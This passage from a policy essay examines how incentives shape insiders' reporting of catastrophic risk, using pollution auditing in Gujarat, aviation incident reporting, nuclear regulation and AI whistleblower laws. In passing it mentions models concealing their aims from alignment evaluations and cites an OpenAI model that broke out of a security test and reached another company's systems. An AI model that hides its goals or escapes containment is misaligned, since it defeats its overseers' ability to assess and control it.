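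The two can both be right only if a later assessment gives a very different answer. Suppose Anthropic publishes one report a year for ten years and each puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent. The combined risk over the decade would be about 1 percent. For the combined risk to be 10 percent with nine of the reports correct, the true figure in the remaining year would have to be about 9 percent. The company would then have to recognise that its newest model was roughly 90 times as dangerous as the earlier ones, and say so while competitors were close behind and its shareholders expected a launch.

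METR's doubts about the method matter most for that year. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their aims. If that happens, a rating of "low" will be less reliable with each new generation of models, even if the people who write it are as worried as Hubinger.

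## Rules that change what insiders gain by reporting risk

If incentives make people understate a risk, changing the incentives should change what they report. The best test of this comes from factory pollution, which researchers can measure directly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, that randomly assigned 473 factories either to the existing audit system or to a new one that made false reports less profitable.

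### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to measure its pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator. The regulator could cancel an auditor's licence for a false report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

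Under the new system, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the result. Engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, so an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

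Near the end of the experiment, the colleges ran the same checks at factories under the old system. The regression results imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often under the new rules. Differences in skill or character between auditors cannot explain that gap, although similar differences between toxicologists might explain the results of the toxicologist surveys.

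Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

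The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. In the laboratory experiment by Moore and colleagues, neither a flat fee nor a reward for accuracy removed the agents' bias. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Gujarat auditors knew their readings were false and could stop inventing them, while the agents believed their valuations.

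Catastrophic risks are also much harder to check with repeat measurements. A college can test a factory's waste water again ten days later, but nobody can directly measure a reactor's 1 in 100,000 chance of a meltdown. Regulators can check some of the evidence behind that estimate, such as equipment failures and near misses, but only if somebody reports them.

### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

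In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such incidents, but many hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

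The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Airline travel has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft also gained better collision and terrain warnings, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

The effect on reporting is clearer in Denmark. After a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, the national control service received 980 reports in a year, compared with about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned less serious events.

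Immunity can also produce too many reports, because people can file them to protect themselves from punishment. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how often incidents happen. Immunity also does little to encourage reporting by people who keep quiet for other reasons, such as the Brazilian laboratory workers who considered their accidents minor.

Even good reports don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In data that the FAA could have examined, investigators later found 85 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there over about three years.

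### Separating the promoter from the regulator

A second approach is to have people who do not have to promote a technology judge its risks. Congress did this in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over reactor development and weapons.

Some of the NRC's later behaviour fits the theory. For example, it withdrew its support for the reassuring summary of the Reactor Safety Study, but only after critics had complained to Congress. The split that created the NRC is also a single case with no comparison group, and the Browns Ferry fire in March 1975 would probably have led to stricter rules anyway.

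Separating nuclear regulation from promotion did not prevent regulatory capture. Most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first staff came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found in 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the new agency.

In late 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but let it run about six weeks past the date by which staff had wanted an inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

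A separate regulator may instead overestimate risk, because it takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for cheap electricity.

### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Confidential reporting helps people admit their own mistakes, but an employee who exposes their employer may lose their career. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US finance law of 2010, offers whistleblowers compensation. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects.

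Koivula and Koch, who both work for groups that support AI whistleblowers, report that the programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties. That total does not show how many of the frauds would have come to light anyway. Better evidence comes from *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022), which compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose employees could already claim similar ones under state law. It estimated that the rewards reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent.

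Rewards attract useless tips as well. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A percentage reward also gives employees a reason to wait while a fraud grows.

A whistleblower's reward must be large to make up for a lost career. Suppose an employee expects to lose $2 million by speaking out and has a 10 percent chance of receiving 20 percent of the penalty. The penalty would have to be $100 million for the employee to break even on average. If a dangerous project is legal, there is no penalty, so the employee would receive no reward for reporting it.

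Legal protection has gaps. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so employees who tell only their employer must rely on an older, weaker law. A ban also cannot prevent every kind of retaliation. Since 1978, federal law had protected nuclear workers who raised safety concerns, but George Galatis's colleagues still turned against him.

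### Whistleblower rules for AI developers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worry AI employees are not illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was an early attempt to deal with this. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower law to AI, and Congress is considering a third approach:

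| | California | European Union | US federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only if they report a violation of the law | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers and former staff | AI employees, and contractors in the version for the defence bill |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Violations, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, safety or national security |
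| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or public authorities; the public only in some cases | The employer or the government |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches explicitly since 2 August 2026 | Not law |

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law, the danger must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

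LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the law a partial success. For the first time, any employee can safely tell the authorities that a company has made misleading claims about its safety framework. But the analysis criticises the high threshold for harm and the exclusion of contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities. It is also unclear which employees count under the law as handling the risk of incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group.

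The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002 percent of a year's revenue if the company has sales of $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. Once the employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

That rule matters because companies can give other reasons for firing people. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who describe the case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

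SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million. It exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. The law can therefore punish a company that hides what it knows, but will have little effect on one that has sincerely and plausibly persuaded itself that the risk is low.

AI developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Reporting only lets them avoid the fine for staying silent, whereas pilots who report gain immunity. A developer may still prefer silence if it thinks nobody will find out, which makes protection for its employees more important.

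The European rules cover more people but protect only those who report a suspected breach of the law. The most advanced developers must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), so insiders can report a developer that fails to do so. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. An employee can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger, but the details vary between countries.

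The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through a whistleblowing channel since November 2025. Employees in California can use it too, but EU law does not protect them from retaliation, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advised the office on the channel.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025, but it has not left committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and a Senate committee had approved different versions of that bill by mid-October.

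The federal proposal would cover smaller dangers than California's law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a security test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this would probably not have expected 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but might have considered it a substantial and specific danger.

There is little evidence yet of how well these rules work. California's attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports each year from January 2027. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent to developers on 24 August 2026, but these do not show that any insider had used the office's reporting channel. An earlier complaint about OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements,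 described by AIWI, prompted a letter from five US senators and influenced later bills, but no regulator has announced any action.

Neither California nor the AI Office pays whistleblowers. Even an award of 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be only $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in shares that researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. AIWI notes that US employees may have a claim under the SEC's whistleblower programme if a company has misled its shareholders. Anthropic's stock market listing makes that route more relevant, but its prospectus already contains general warnings of catastrophe, so an employee would need evidence of something more specific.

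The authorities also need people who can judge what whistleblowers tell them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. California relies on the companies' own expertise and tries to verify their claims, an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines. Of that paper's many co-authors and advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. A ban on hiring people with industry ties would reduce the danger of regulatory capture, but governments would have fewer people who can tell whether a company's safety claims are true.
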